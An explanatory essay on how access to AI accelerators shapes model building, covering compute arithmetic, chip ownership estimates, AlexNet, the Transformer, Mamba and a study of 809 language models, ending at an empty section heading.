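# How access to specialised hardware shapes which AI systems get built and how they behave

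## What AI chips do and who controls access to them

Developers train and run large AI models on accelerators, chips that do the arithmetic of neural networks many operations at a time. The most widely used kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), originally a chip for drawing images on a screen, and the American company Nvidia sells most of the GPUs that AI developers use. Google designs its own accelerator, the tensor processing unit (TPU), as do Amazon (Trainium) and the Chinese company Huawei (Ascend). Accelerators are expensive, a handful of firms own most of them, and the United States restricts which ones Chinese companies may buy.

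Compute means either the capacity of AI chips or the amount of calculation a job takes. A model needs compute for both training and inference. Training sets the model's parameters, the numbers inside it (also called weights). Inference is running the trained model to produce answers, and it continues for as long as anyone uses the model. A language model processes text in tokens, which are often parts of words.

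Both jobs need scarce chips, so access to those chips probably makes a difference, though it is less clear how much and to what. *Computational Power and AI* (Vipra and Myers West, 2023), a guide from the AI Now Institute, argues that compute affects who can build AI and what kind of AI they build. The chips may also affect how a finished model behaves.

### The arithmetic and its four limits

A neural network keeps its parameters in large tables. To process a token, the computer turns it into a list of numbers, multiplies those numbers by the entries in a table, adds up the products, and uses the sums as the list for the next table. A network with 70 billion parameters needs roughly 70 billion multiplications and as many additions for every token. Almost none of the multiplications within a table have to wait for another, so a chip with thousands of small arithmetic units can do thousands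 of them at once. An ordinary processor is better at following long, varied sequences of instructions, but that is of little use here. According to Vipra and Myers West, the best AI chips were 10 to 1,000 times more cost-effective than the best ordinary processors.

Four properties of accelerators limit what a developer can build with them. Arithmetic speed determines how long a calculation takes. Memory determines how large a model a chip can hold and how quickly data reaches the arithmetic units. Interconnect, the links that carry data between chips, determines how many chips can usefully work on one model. Numerical precision, the number of bits a chip uses to store each number, determines how coarsely it rounds.

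Arithmetic speed gets the headlines, but memory is often what runs out. At two bytes each, 70 billion parameters fill 140 gigabytes, and an Nvidia H100, the GPU that serves as the usual yardstick, holds 80. Moving the numbers is a problem too. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, put the energy cost of fetching 64 bits from memory outside the processor at 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, against a few picojoules for an operation on the chip. They use a standard formula for the speed that a chip can reach:

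speed = the smaller of P and B × I

How fast a chip runs a job depends on its peak arithmetic speed, the rate at which it reads memory, and the number of operations the job performs on each byte it reads. When a model writes an answer for a single user, the chip reads each two-byte parameter to do one multiplication and one addition, which is about one operation per byte. An H100 can do nearly 300 operations in the time it takes to read a byte, so almost all of its arithmetic capacity sits idle unless the operator serves many users with each reading of the parameters.

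This limit has already affected how developers design models. While a model writes, the chip stores intermediate results for all the earlier text, separately for each conversation. Patel and Singh calculate that, for a text of 128,000 tokens, these results would take up 68.7 gigabytes in Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, about five times the size of the parameters themselves, although Llama 2 cannot actually take in a text that long. The figure is 17.2 gigabytes for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, in which groups of components share their stored results.

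Interconnect, the links between chips, matters because no large model fits on one chip. Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters, on 16,000 H100s. Chips that train a model together have to exchange results at every step, and slow links leave them idle. A thousand chips scattered over a dozen sites are therefore much less useful for training than a thousand in one building.

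Three number formats come up often. Each uses one bit for the sign and divides the rest between an exponent, which determines the range of sizes the format can express, and a fraction, which determines how precisely it can express them.

| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Largest number | Gap between 1 and the next number up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 8 | 23 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 0.0000001 |
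| fp16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | about 0.001 |
| bf16 | 8 | 7 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 0.008 |

Halving the bits in each number halves the memory that a model needs and usually at least doubles the arithmetic speed, which is why developers accept the rounding. Numbers can grow too large for fp16. The bf16 format has the same range as fp32 but rounds more coarsely. For example, adding 0.003 to 1 twice in bf16 gives 1, because the chip rounds the sum back down each time. Adding the two small numbers to each other first gives a total of 1.006, which rounds up to about 1.008. The order of the additions can therefore change the result, and different chips add in different orders. Many chips keep their running totals in fp32, which makes the discrepancy far smaller but doesn't remove it.

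### What a training run takes

The usual estimate of the compute for training a language model is

training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single floating-point operation such as a multiplication or an addition. The 6 comes from the arithmetic above. Passing a token through the model costs two operations for each parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about four more. (Inference needs only the first two.) The formula leaves out some of the work on very long texts, and in a model where each token passes through only some of the parameters, only those count.

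Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, the size of Meta's Llama 3 70B, takes 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the figure Patel and Singh also give. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second, about 40% of what Nvidia advertises for an H100 at 16 bits, a developer with 1,000 chips finishes in about 182 days, while one with 16,000 finishes in about 11 if the interconnect is good enough to keep all of them busy.

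By this calculation, the smaller developer can build the same model if it waits, or it can finish in 11 days by training a model with a quarter of the parameters on a quarter of the tokens. But the calculation understates the smaller developer's disadvantage, because it leaves out the trials developers run on small models to test designs and data mixtures before they commit to a large one. A trial that takes a hundredth of the full compute lasts nearly two days on 1,000 chips and under three hours on 16,000. In the 182 days that the smaller developer spends on its one run, the larger can do the same run and about 1,500 such trials.

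OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 for inference and the other half for research and training, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that most of OpenAI's research and training compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. A developer with few chips can run fewer experiments, so it has to rely much more on other people's published results, or guess.

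### Owning, renting, allotment and permission

Some companies, including Google, Meta and SpaceX, own their chips. An owner decides whether to use its chips itself or rent them to others. SpaceX's AI laboratory, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), mostly uses two sites near Memphis, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), SpaceX agreed in May 2026 to rent Anthropic, a rival of SpaceXAI, all of Colossus 1, which has over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, and part of Colossus 2 for $1.25 billion a month.

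OpenAI and Anthropic rent virtually all their computing capacity from cloud companies. Renting spares them the cost of building data centres but exposes them to their suppliers' prices and priorities. That is a weak position when compute is scarce, and Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that the industry was not buying enough to meet demand that year. The supplier also influences which chips the renter gets. OpenAI has overwhelmingly used Nvidia chips. Anthropic rents from Amazon and Google, which make their own, and Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's Trainium2 provided around half of Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2025 (measured by electrical power), with Nvidia GPUs and Google's TPUs making up the rest. Both companies may soon own some of the capacity they use. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that the chip company Broadcom is arranging finance for more than 20 gigawatts of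 capacity for them by the end of 2028, and that its chief executive predicts they will run their own data centres. These forecasts call for some caution because Broadcom is selling the chips.

A large firm allots its researchers a share of its chips, so they don't have to buy or rent their own. Google DeepMind competes for Google's chips with the advertising business, search and outside cloud customers. Public bodies similarly grant university researchers time on public machines, but usually have far less to share out. In 2023 Vipra and Myers West reported that the largest recent model from academia had used 1% of the compute of the largest from industry. They also noted that the original plan for America's National AI Research Resource would have amounted to one or a few contracts with the big cloud companies, in which case the public body would itself be renting computing power.

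Access also depends on government permission. US export controls keep Nvidia's most advanced chips from Chinese buyers however much money they have, though Chinese companies can still rent computing capacity abroad.

### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Epoch AI compares chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Because chips take months to install, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the number in operation at perhaps 12 to 16 million.

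Ownership of AI chips is very concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world total in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings alone at about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world's stock. Just under 4 million of those come from TPUs, with an interval of 3.1 to 4.5 million. All Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, or roughly 1 million H100-equivalents, excluding smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad. Epoch AI thinks smuggling may be significant but doubts that it involves the millions of chips needed to close the gap.

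Use is a different matter from ownership, and harder to estimate. The table gives Epoch AI's medians for five American developers, in H100-equivalents.

| Developer | Main source of chips | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90% interval, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | rented | 386,000 | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | allotted by Google | 420,000 | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
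| Anthropic | rented | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | allotted by Meta | 248,000 | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | allotted by SpaceX | 203,000 | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The median estimates for the richest laboratories in 2025 add up to about 6.1 million chips, between 38% and 51% of those in operation. Together, these laboratories had only about half of the world's AI compute, and probably less. Likely uses of the rest include recommendation systems, models for images or biology, and work by smaller developers.

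Some rows are much more reliable than others. OpenAI has disclosed the electrical power of its data centres (1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025), and an independent estimate based on its reported spending gives a similar figure, 1.64 million. Anthropic's row rests mainly on a leaked OpenAI memo that put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's. But Anthropic's reported spending on cloud compute in 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI offers several possible explanations, such as cheaper chips and growth late in the year, but doesn't settle on one. The DeepMind and Meta figures depend mostly on the share of chips that the parent company allots to each. Epoch AI admits to guessing these shares, at between a third and two-thirds of Google's fleet and between 33% and 80% of Meta's. The SpaceXAI figure is 615,000 in the announcement and 635,000 in the documentation.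 I would not draw conclusions from whether OpenAI or DeepMind ranks higher.

 The intervals overlap almost entirely, and either laboratory could have been ahead.

An H100-equivalent measures peak arithmetic speed at 8 bits but not memory or interconnect, so two fleets with the same rating can differ in what they can train. The figures also go out of date quickly. OpenAI's capacity grew about 17-fold in two years, and its president has testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple the year before. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, and its spending is growing faster than OpenAI's.

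### What would count against the claim

The claim to be tested is that access to accelerators affects who can build a model, which design they choose, what they drop, and what the finished system does. Access could not matter much if developers with very different access produced similar systems at about the same time. Differences between systems built with the same access would also count against the claim, because they would have to come from the developers' data, staff, money or algorithms.

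The Chinese company Z.ai makes GLM-5.3, which Epoch AI ranks as the best open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) on its index of cyber capabilities. It performs about as well as the leading closed models did six to seven months earlier. Chinese companies own only about a twentieth of the world's AI compute, so such a small gap is hard to reconcile with the idea that ability simply follows the number of chips. It fits better with the claim that access to chips shapes how models are designed, because a developer short of chips may reach a similar level of ability by building its model differently. The shortage would then have shaped the system even though the test scores look alike.

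Revenue makes the comparison harder still, because chips help a developer build a good model and a good model brings in revenue to pay for more chips. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, and large new contracts for compute followed. If the developers with the most chips have the best models at a given moment, that doesn't show which came first. Cases where access changed for reasons unrelated to the developer's success are more informative, such as when a government bans a chip or a public body grants a fixed number of hours of computing time. Researchers can test the effect on behaviour more cleanly by running a model with the same parameters on different chips and comparing the answers.

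## AlexNet and the Transformer: designs that suited the chips at hand

Chips can shape a model even when they are cheap and easy to buy. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that won many researchers over to neural networks in 2012, trained on two graphics cards made for video games. The Transformer, the 2017 design behind most of today's language models, trained on one machine with eight GPUs. Many other laboratories could have afforded either set-up. The available chips influenced both designs through the operations they did quickly and the amount of memory they had.

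### AlexNet, a network cut in half

AlexNet is a convolutional network, which slides small grids of parameters, called kernels, across an image. Kernels in the first layer respond to simple patterns such as an edge or a patch of colour, and later layers respond to combinations of these. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton described AlexNet in 2012 in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. It had 60 million parameters in eight layers, the first five of them convolutional. They trained it on 1.2 million labelled photographs from the ImageNet collection to sort images into 1,000 categories.

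AlexNet was too big to train on one Nvidia GTX 580, a GPU with 3 gigabytes of memory. Its parameters would fill only 240 megabytes at four bytes each, but during training a GPU must also store the intermediate results for every picture in a batch until it has calculated how to adjust the parameters. The researchers therefore put half of the kernels on each of two GPUs. Passing results between the GPUs takes time, so they allowed it only at some layers. Kernels in the third layer could use all the results from the second layer, but kernels in the second, fourth and fifth layers could use only the results on their own GPU. The last three layers used results from both GPUs. Training took five to six days.

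AlexNet had an error rate of 15.3% in the 2012 ImageNet contest, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. An error means that the right label was not among the program's five best guesses. The 15.3% comes from averaging seven networks, two of which had first trained on a larger set of 15 million images. A single network had an error rate of 18.2%, still far better than the runner-up, which also averaged several classifiers.

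The second GPU accounted for little of that lead. When Krizhevsky and colleagues trained a network on one GPU, with half as many kernels in most of its convolutional layers, its error rate was only 1.2 percentage points higher. The comparison somewhat favours the one-GPU network, which kept its last convolutional layer at full size and so had about as many parameters. A researcher could probably have won the contest with a single gaming card, but would have struggled with only ordinary processors, because large convolutional networks had until then required too much computation to run on high-resolution images.

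The split between two GPUs affected what the network learned. Of the 96 kernels in the first layer, the 48 on one GPU came to respond to patterns largely regardless of colour, while the 48 on the other responded largely to particular colours. The researchers saw this division in every run, whatever the random starting values, although the two GPUs could swap roles. They attributed it to the restricted connections between the GPUs. Nobody had programmed the division, and nothing about photographs requires exactly two groups of kernels, so this is a clear case of a memory limit affecting a finished model's parameters. It is weaker evidence of an effect on behaviour, because the researchers did not report whether the division changed which images the network got wrong, and an unsplit network would presumably learn both kinds of kernel too, without separating them.

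Much of AlexNet's success had causes other than hardware. A network of its size could not have learned much of use from the sets of a few tens of thousands of images that were common until shortly before, though data can't explain its lead over the runner-up, because the contest gave every entrant the same 1.2 million photographs. Better algorithms also helped. With a simpler formula for each neuron's output, max(0, x), a test network reached a given error rate six times faster than with a traditional formula, and Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that they could not have experimented with such large networks without it. They also wrote their own highly optimised GPU code, which took skill that a rival could not get just by buying two graphics cards.

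### Why attention suits a GPU

Before 2017 the leading programs for translation were mostly recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads a sentence in order and keeps a running summary of it, a list of numbers called the hidden state. At each token it calculates

new state = f(previous state, current token)

A recurrent network can't start on the hundredth token until it has the state after the 99th, which depends on the state after the 98th, and so on back to the first. Having thousands of arithmetic units doesn't reduce the number of steps that must run in order. A GPU can process many sentences in parallel, but each takes up memory, and long sentences use it up quickly.

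Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, got rid of the running state. Their Transformer relies on an operation called attention. For each token the model calculates three lists of numbers, known as a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the token's query by the key of every token, entry by entry, and adds up the products to get a score for how relevant each token is. It then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the token's output is the average of all the values under those weights. With the queries, keys and values stacked in tables Q, K and V, the calculation for the whole text is

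attention = softmax(QKᵀ / √k) V

where k is the length of a key and softmax is the function that turns scores into weights. No token's output depends on another token's output from the same layer, so a GPU can calculate them all at once. The layers still have to run in order, but the original Transformer had only six on each side, one stack for reading the source sentence and one for writing the translation. Nearly all the work consists of multiplying one table by another, which GPUs do very well and which Google built its TPUs to do.

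The table compares the two designs for a text of n tokens, leaving out constant factors. The lists passed between layers have d = 512 entries, as in the smaller of the two Transformers.

| Type of layer | Arithmetic grows with | Steps that must wait for each other | Arithmetic, 50 tokens | Arithmetic, 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | n × d² | n | 13 million | 262 million |
| Attention | n² × d | a fixed number | 1.3 million | 512 million |

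For a sentence of 50 tokens, attention needs a tenth of the arithmetic of a recurrent layer and fewer steps, so it would have been faster on almost any machine. For 1,000 tokens it needs twice the arithmetic, and is faster only if the machine can do much of it in parallel.

The method for scoring a query against a key directly shows the influence of the hardware and its software. The two common options were additive attention and the multiplication described above. Vaswani and colleagues judged them similar in theoretical complexity but chose multiplication, which was much faster in practice because programmers had already optimised the code for it. With long keys, however, multiplication gave worse results than additive attention. They suspected that the scores were growing too large, so they added the division by √k to correct for this.

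The smaller Transformer trained in 12 hours on a machine with eight Nvidia P100 GPUs, and the larger in 3.5 days. The larger scored 28.4 for English to German on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, more than two points above the best earlier system. Its training took an estimated 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the same as Google's recurrent system GNMT, which scored 24.6. The smaller Transformer scored 27.3 with a seventh of that compute. These estimates multiply training time by the speed of the chips, so they count a GPU's idle capacity as if it had been used. The figures therefore can't show how much of the Transformer's advantage came from attention being better per operation on any chip, and how much came from it making fuller use of GPUs.

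The Transformer's advantage in parallel work applies mainly to training and to reading a prompt. When it writes, it produces one token at a time, like a recurrent network, and it has to keep stored results for all the earlier text.

### The hardware lottery and its critics

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) coined the title term for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Her oldest example is Charles Babbage's analytical engine of 1837, a programmable computer that he never built, partly because he had difficulty making parts precisely enough. Others rediscovered its main ideas a century later.

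Neural networks are her main example. She dates backpropagation, the method for calculating how to adjust a network's parameters, to 1963, with reinventions in 1976 and 1988. Deep convolutional networks appeared in 1982, and by 1989 researchers were training them with backpropagation. Yet it took about three decades for most of the field to accept deep networks as promising. Hooker blames ordinary processors, which pass data to and from memory through a narrow channel and are bad at multiplying large matrices. The special-purpose AI machines of the 1980s were mostly designed for logic programming, and the popular programming languages LISP and Prolog also suited rule-based AI. Chips for neural networks existed, but they had too few buyers to pay for their development. Then video games created a mass market for GPUs. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network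 to recognise cats, and a year later another group did the same with two cores and four GPUs.

This history is good evidence that unsuitable chips can delay an idea, but weaker evidence that chips were the only thing missing. Large sets of labelled images arrived at about the same time as usable GPUs, so a laboratory with a modern GPU in 1995 would have had few images to train on.

Capsule networks are Hooker's example of an idea that may be losing now. In these networks, groups of neurons pass on lists of numbers instead of single numbers, and route each list according to how well the groups agree. They were meant to fix weaknesses of convolutional networks, such as trouble with rotated objects. Barham and Isard (2019), in *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut*, found that they could program the main operation fairly efficiently for an ordinary processor but not for a GPU or a TPU.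 Software for accelerators relies on a small set of carefully tuned routines, none of which matched the operation. Their best workaround was to rearrange the data to fit existing routines, which meant copying about a hundred times more data than the calculation needed. Tools that generate new routines automatically often did badly too. Even for an ordinary convolution, an hour's search still left the code eight times slower.

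Barham and Isard describe how the chips favour software built from large, inflexible routines, which in turn determine how researchers write their programs. Their experience supports Hooker's claim that specialised chips make unusual ideas more expensive to try. It doesn't show that capsule networks would have beaten convolutional ones on a chip better suited to them, and Hooker concedes that it is hard to work out how an idea would have fared on different hardware.

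The main objection is that the winners deserved to win. Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg, two Google DeepMind engineers, set out both sides on the blog Computer Architecture Today. They link the objection to the computer scientist Rich Sutton, who argued that the methods that make the best use of growing compute win in the end. By that standard, deep learning "won fair and square". Ideas may even compete on more equal terms if everyone uses the same kind of chip. Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg are more worried, because they see a feedback loop in which chips favour certain algorithms, those algorithms come to dominate, and manufacturers then specialise their chips further. If they are right, today's accelerators fit Transformers so closely partly because the Transformer succeeded.

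It is hard to tell whether a design won because it suited the hardware or because it was better, since speed on real chips is part of being better. A team with eight GPUs and a few days wants the best translations it can get from them, and a design that would be superior on hardware it can't buy is no use to it. Still, the two explanations lead to different predictions. If the Transformer won only because it suited the hardware, a rival should catch up on different chips, or once someone rebuilds the rival for the same chips. If attention has other merits, the Transformer should keep some of its lead.

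### Rebuilding a recurrent rival for the GPU

State-space models are the nearest thing to such a test. Like older recurrent networks, they carry a state from token to token, and the state stays the same size however long the text gets. In simplified form, the update is

new state = a × previous state + b

where b carries the information from the current token. Before 2023, designers of the main family of these models fixed the update rule in advance, so that every token got the same treatment. Each output is then a weighted sum of earlier inputs with fixed weights, and a GPU can calculate all the outputs at once. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, trace this restriction to efficiency and show what it cost. A model with fixed weights has difficulty copying certain tokens out of a text when irrelevant ones separate them at random intervals, because it can't choose what to remember.

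Their model, Mamba, lets the update depend on the token. That rules out the fixed-weight shortcut, but another one exists because two updates in a row combine into one of the same form:

a₂ × (a₁ × state + b₁) + b₂ = (a₂a₁) × state + (a₂b₁ + b₂)

A GPU can combine neighbouring updates in pairs simultaneously, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. This method, called a parallel scan, processes 1,000 tokens in about ten rounds. Most older recurrent networks can't use it because their f does not combine this way. Gu and Dao also kept the large intermediate state in the GPU's fastest memory. They reported that Mamba generated text five times as fast as Transformers of similar size, and that a 3-billion-parameter version matched Transformers twice as large.

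The faster way to run Mamba depends on the chip, even when the model and its parameters stay the same. In *The Hyperscale Lottery*, Geens, De Schouwer and colleagues (2026) timed Mamba's state updates on an Nvidia A100 GPU. The scan needs 58% more arithmetic than going through the tokens in order, yet it ran 31 times faster. They also estimated the whole model's speed on a hypothetical small chip serving one user, where the sequential version was slightly faster, at 673 tokens a second against 657.

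Even with the scan, Mamba did not suit GPUs well. *SF-Mamba* (2026), a paper on using the design for images, points out that each sequence has to occupy at least 32 of the GPU's parallel threads, a requirement of the GPU rather than the calculation. A scan also makes no use of the matrix-multiplication units that provide most of an accelerator's speed, as *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025) explains. Despite its theoretical savings, Mamba did not consistently use fewer GPU resources than a Transformer, according to *Visual Mamba* (2024), a survey of models for images.

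Tri Dao and Albert Gu changed the model itself to deal with these problems. In Mamba-2 (*Transformers are SSMs*, 2024), all the entries of a state within one component fade at the same rate, whereas Mamba allowed each entry its own rate. This lets the GPU do most of the work as matrix multiplication. They also rearranged the layers so that GPUs sharing a model exchange results once per block instead of twice. Geens and colleagues found that Mamba-2's state updates ran about 26% faster on an A100 than Mamba's scan.

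*Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026), by a team that includes Gu and Dao, reports that Mamba-2 gave up some expressive power for simpler and faster training, and that it performs worse than Mamba when both have the same inference budget. The paper also describes a weakness that the two models share. Both multiply the old state by numbers between 0 and 1, which can shrink it but can't flip its sign. To tell whether a string of digits contains an odd or even number of 1s, a model needs something that flips each time it reads a 1. Mamba-2 did no better than random guessing on tests of this kind, although a simple recurrent network of the older type can solve them.

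Here a design choice made for efficiency changed what the finished model could do, an effect that AlexNet's colour split does not show. The GPU did not strictly require that choice, however. The earlier models used a simplification that ran fast on the chips, but Mamba-3 lets the state rotate as well as fade with little extra computation, and it solves the arithmetic tests almost perfectly.

Mamba-3 also reflects a change in what developers need from their GPUs. The Transformer's great advantage in 2017 was fast training, but inference now takes up a growing share of compute. When Mamba generates text, it does only about 2.5 operations for every byte it reads from memory, far too few to keep an H100 busy. One version of Mamba-3 does up to four times as many operations each time it reads its state, which improves its answers, and still takes about as long per token as Mamba-2. At 1.5 billion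 parameters, this version scored an average of 2.2 percentage points higher than a Transformer across language tests.

That extra arithmetic slows a model down unless the chip has capacity to spare. Geens and colleagues estimate that on a small device reading a prompt for one user, the version of Mamba-3 that uses it takes 22% longer than Mamba-2 with 880 million parameters and 48% longer with 15 million. They conclude that researchers are fitting new designs to large data centres to the detriment of phones, headsets and robots. The estimates come from calculations for a hypothetical chip, and the two percentages appear to come from different methods. A simpler calculation in the same paper implies about 13% for the larger model. Mamba-2, which its designers also adapted to data-centre GPUs, came out slightly faster than Mamba on the small chip. A developer for small devices can also use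 the plainer version of Mamba-3, which omits the extra arithmetic and still scored better than Mamba-2. The slowdown is probably real, but it applies to one option within one family of models.

The comparison with the Transformer at 1.5 billion parameters suggests that a recurrent design can compete once rebuilt for the GPU. The result is small-scale and comes from the recurrent design's own developers, who trained each model on 100 billion tokens. By the usual formula, that takes about 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly 1/7,000 of the compute for Llama 3 70B. A design that does well at that size can still fall behind at a larger one.

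The evidence from large models concerns hybrids, which use attention in some layers and a recurrent design in others. Nvidia, Tencent and the developers of the Chinese model Kimi all published such models in 2025, and Lahoti and colleagues write that these hybrids match pure Transformers at much higher efficiency. Lahoti and colleagues have an interest in the claim, since some of the hybrids use Mamba-2 layers, and they rely on the developers' own reports. If the claim holds, the pure Transformer owed some of its dominance to the lack of a rival that ran well on GPUs. But the developers kept some attention even though recurrent layers now run well on the same chips. Habit and existing software may be part of the reason. Another reason is probably that attention keeps the whole text available, while a recurrent model, as Gu and Dao describe, has to compress the text into a state of fixed size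 and may lose a detail that it needs later.

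## A study of 809 language models: how much of their performance compute explains

AlexNet and the Transformer show that chips can influence a design, but two cases can't show how much compute matters in general. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 to find out whether the leading developers have techniques their rivals lack or simply train with more compute. They concluded that compute accounts for most of the performance of the very best models, while technique matters much more below that level. The conclusion about the best models is based on compute figures for a handful of them, and some of those figures are probably wrong.

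### The data and the equation

Mertens and colleagues measured performance with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge and reasoning, and adjusted the scores so that pure guessing earns zero. Most of the scores come from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking of open-weight models that the company Hugging Face ran until March 2025. They calculated training compute with the usual formula. Many of the models are adapted from the same base models (770 models on the leaderboard come from 211 base models), so the study has far fewer than 809 independent values for compute.

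They fitted this equation to the data:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = a + b × log₁₀(C) + period + developer + remainder

- y is the model's score as a fraction, so y / (1 − y) is the odds of a correct answer and the left side is the log-odds. A score can't pass 100%, but log-odds have no upper limit.
- a is a constant that sets the starting level.
- C is training compute in FLOP, and b is the amount that each tenfold increase in compute adds to the log-odds.
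- The period term is the same for all models released in one of three periods of nine to twelve months. It stands for progress shared by the whole field.
- The developer term is the same for all models from one developer, and stands for its "secret sauce". Ten large developers have their own terms, and the rest fall into three groups.
- The remainder is whatever else makes a model better or worse than the other terms predict.

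The estimate for b is 0.79. Ten times more compute therefore multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^0.79, or about 2.2. For a model that scores 50%, this raises the odds from 1 to 2.2 and the score to 2.2 / 3.2, or about 69%. Another tenfold increase takes it to 83%. A model that starts at 90% gains only five points from ten times more compute.

The same equation can express the other terms as multiples of compute:

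equivalent compute = 10^(term / b)

The term for the last period is 0.692, which means that shared progress reduced the compute needed to reach a given score by a factor of 7.5 between the first period and the last. The term for the middle period is already 0.702, so all of the measured progress came before the middle period.

### Compute across all models and at the top

Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the variation in scores. The developer explains 14% and the period about 7%, which leaves 47% unexplained. To calculate these shares, the researchers added the three factors to the equation in every possible order and averaged how much each improved the fit. Compute's share rises to 45% among the 122 models from major developers.

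Compute efficiency differs greatly between developers. Nvidia and Microsoft got about 60 times as much out of a given amount of compute as small developers did, while the Chinese company DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much. For OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the estimates are too uncertain to show any advantage over small developers. Efficiency also varies within a company. After allowing for release date and developer, a model at the 90th percentile is 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th.

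The researchers compared the best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, and training compute increased about 5,000-fold, from 10^23.9 to 10^27.6 FLOP. They attribute 77% of Llama 2 70B's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's to compute, and summarise these shares as 80–90%. They also compared the first model to score 15% with the smallest model from a major developer to reach that score. The table shows how much each factor contributed to the two changes, in log-odds.

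| Factor | Best model: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Smallest model above 15%: Google's Flan-UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Remainder | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total (rounded separately) | +2.5 | +0.1 |

By this estimate, the extra compute alone would have raised Llama 2 70B's score to about 89%, higher than GPT-4.5's. But Minitron 4B slightly outscored Flan-UL2 with a fiftieth of the compute. With small developers included, the reduction is nearly 8,000-fold.

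Minitron 4B's low compute use is less impressive than it looks from these numbers. Nvidia made it by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model it had already trained, and the study appears to count only the compute used to retrain the smaller one. Mertens and colleagues count the use of such "teacher" models as part of a developer's secret sauce. A developer can use this method only if it has the chips to train a large model first, or if someone else has published one.

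### How firm the result at the top is

The 77% and 88% figures depend on an arbitrary starting amount of compute. Calculating the share of a score that comes from compute requires a starting amount because the logarithm of compute has no natural zero. The study's coefficients reproduce both figures if the starting amount is about 10^18 FLOP, but 10^21 FLOP would give 62% and 84%. The changes in the table don't depend on the starting amount, so they are better evidence.

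The study's figure for GPT-4.5's compute is also doubtful. OpenAI has not published one, and the study uses an estimate from the website LifeArchitect that looks too high. If each H100 sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second, 100,000 of them would have needed about three years to do that much computation. OpenAI's entire estimated capacity at the end of 2024 would have needed about ten months. Even if the true figure was a tenth of the estimate, the extra compute would account for 2.1 of the 2.5 in log-odds.

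The value of b matters more. Among the larger half of the major developers' models, ten times more compute adds 0.47 to the log-odds instead of 0.79. With that value, the 5,000-fold increase accounts for 1.7 of the 2.5, and a 500-fold increase accounts for 1.3, about half.

Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without LifeArchitect's estimates and found that compute was still the main source of progress among the best models. The best remaining model, DeepSeek-V3, scores 73.2%. Compute accounts for 1.5 log-odds of its lead over Llama 2 70B. The paper gives the total lead as 2.5, the same as for GPT-4.5, but the scores of DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 2 70B imply 1.8.

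A more serious problem with this check is that the study seems to overstate DeepSeek-V3's training compute. The model is a mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, so it uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token. The formula requires counting only the parameters in use, but the study's figure of 10^25.8 FLOP matches the result for all 671 billion and the model's 14.8 trillion training tokens. Counting only the 37 billion gives about 10^24.5 FLOP, an eighteenth as much. If b stayed the same, compute would then account for only about 0.5 of the 1.8, and most of the improvement between the two open models would have come from technique. The study's modest efficiency figure for DeepSeek is probably too low for the same reason.

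### From compute to access

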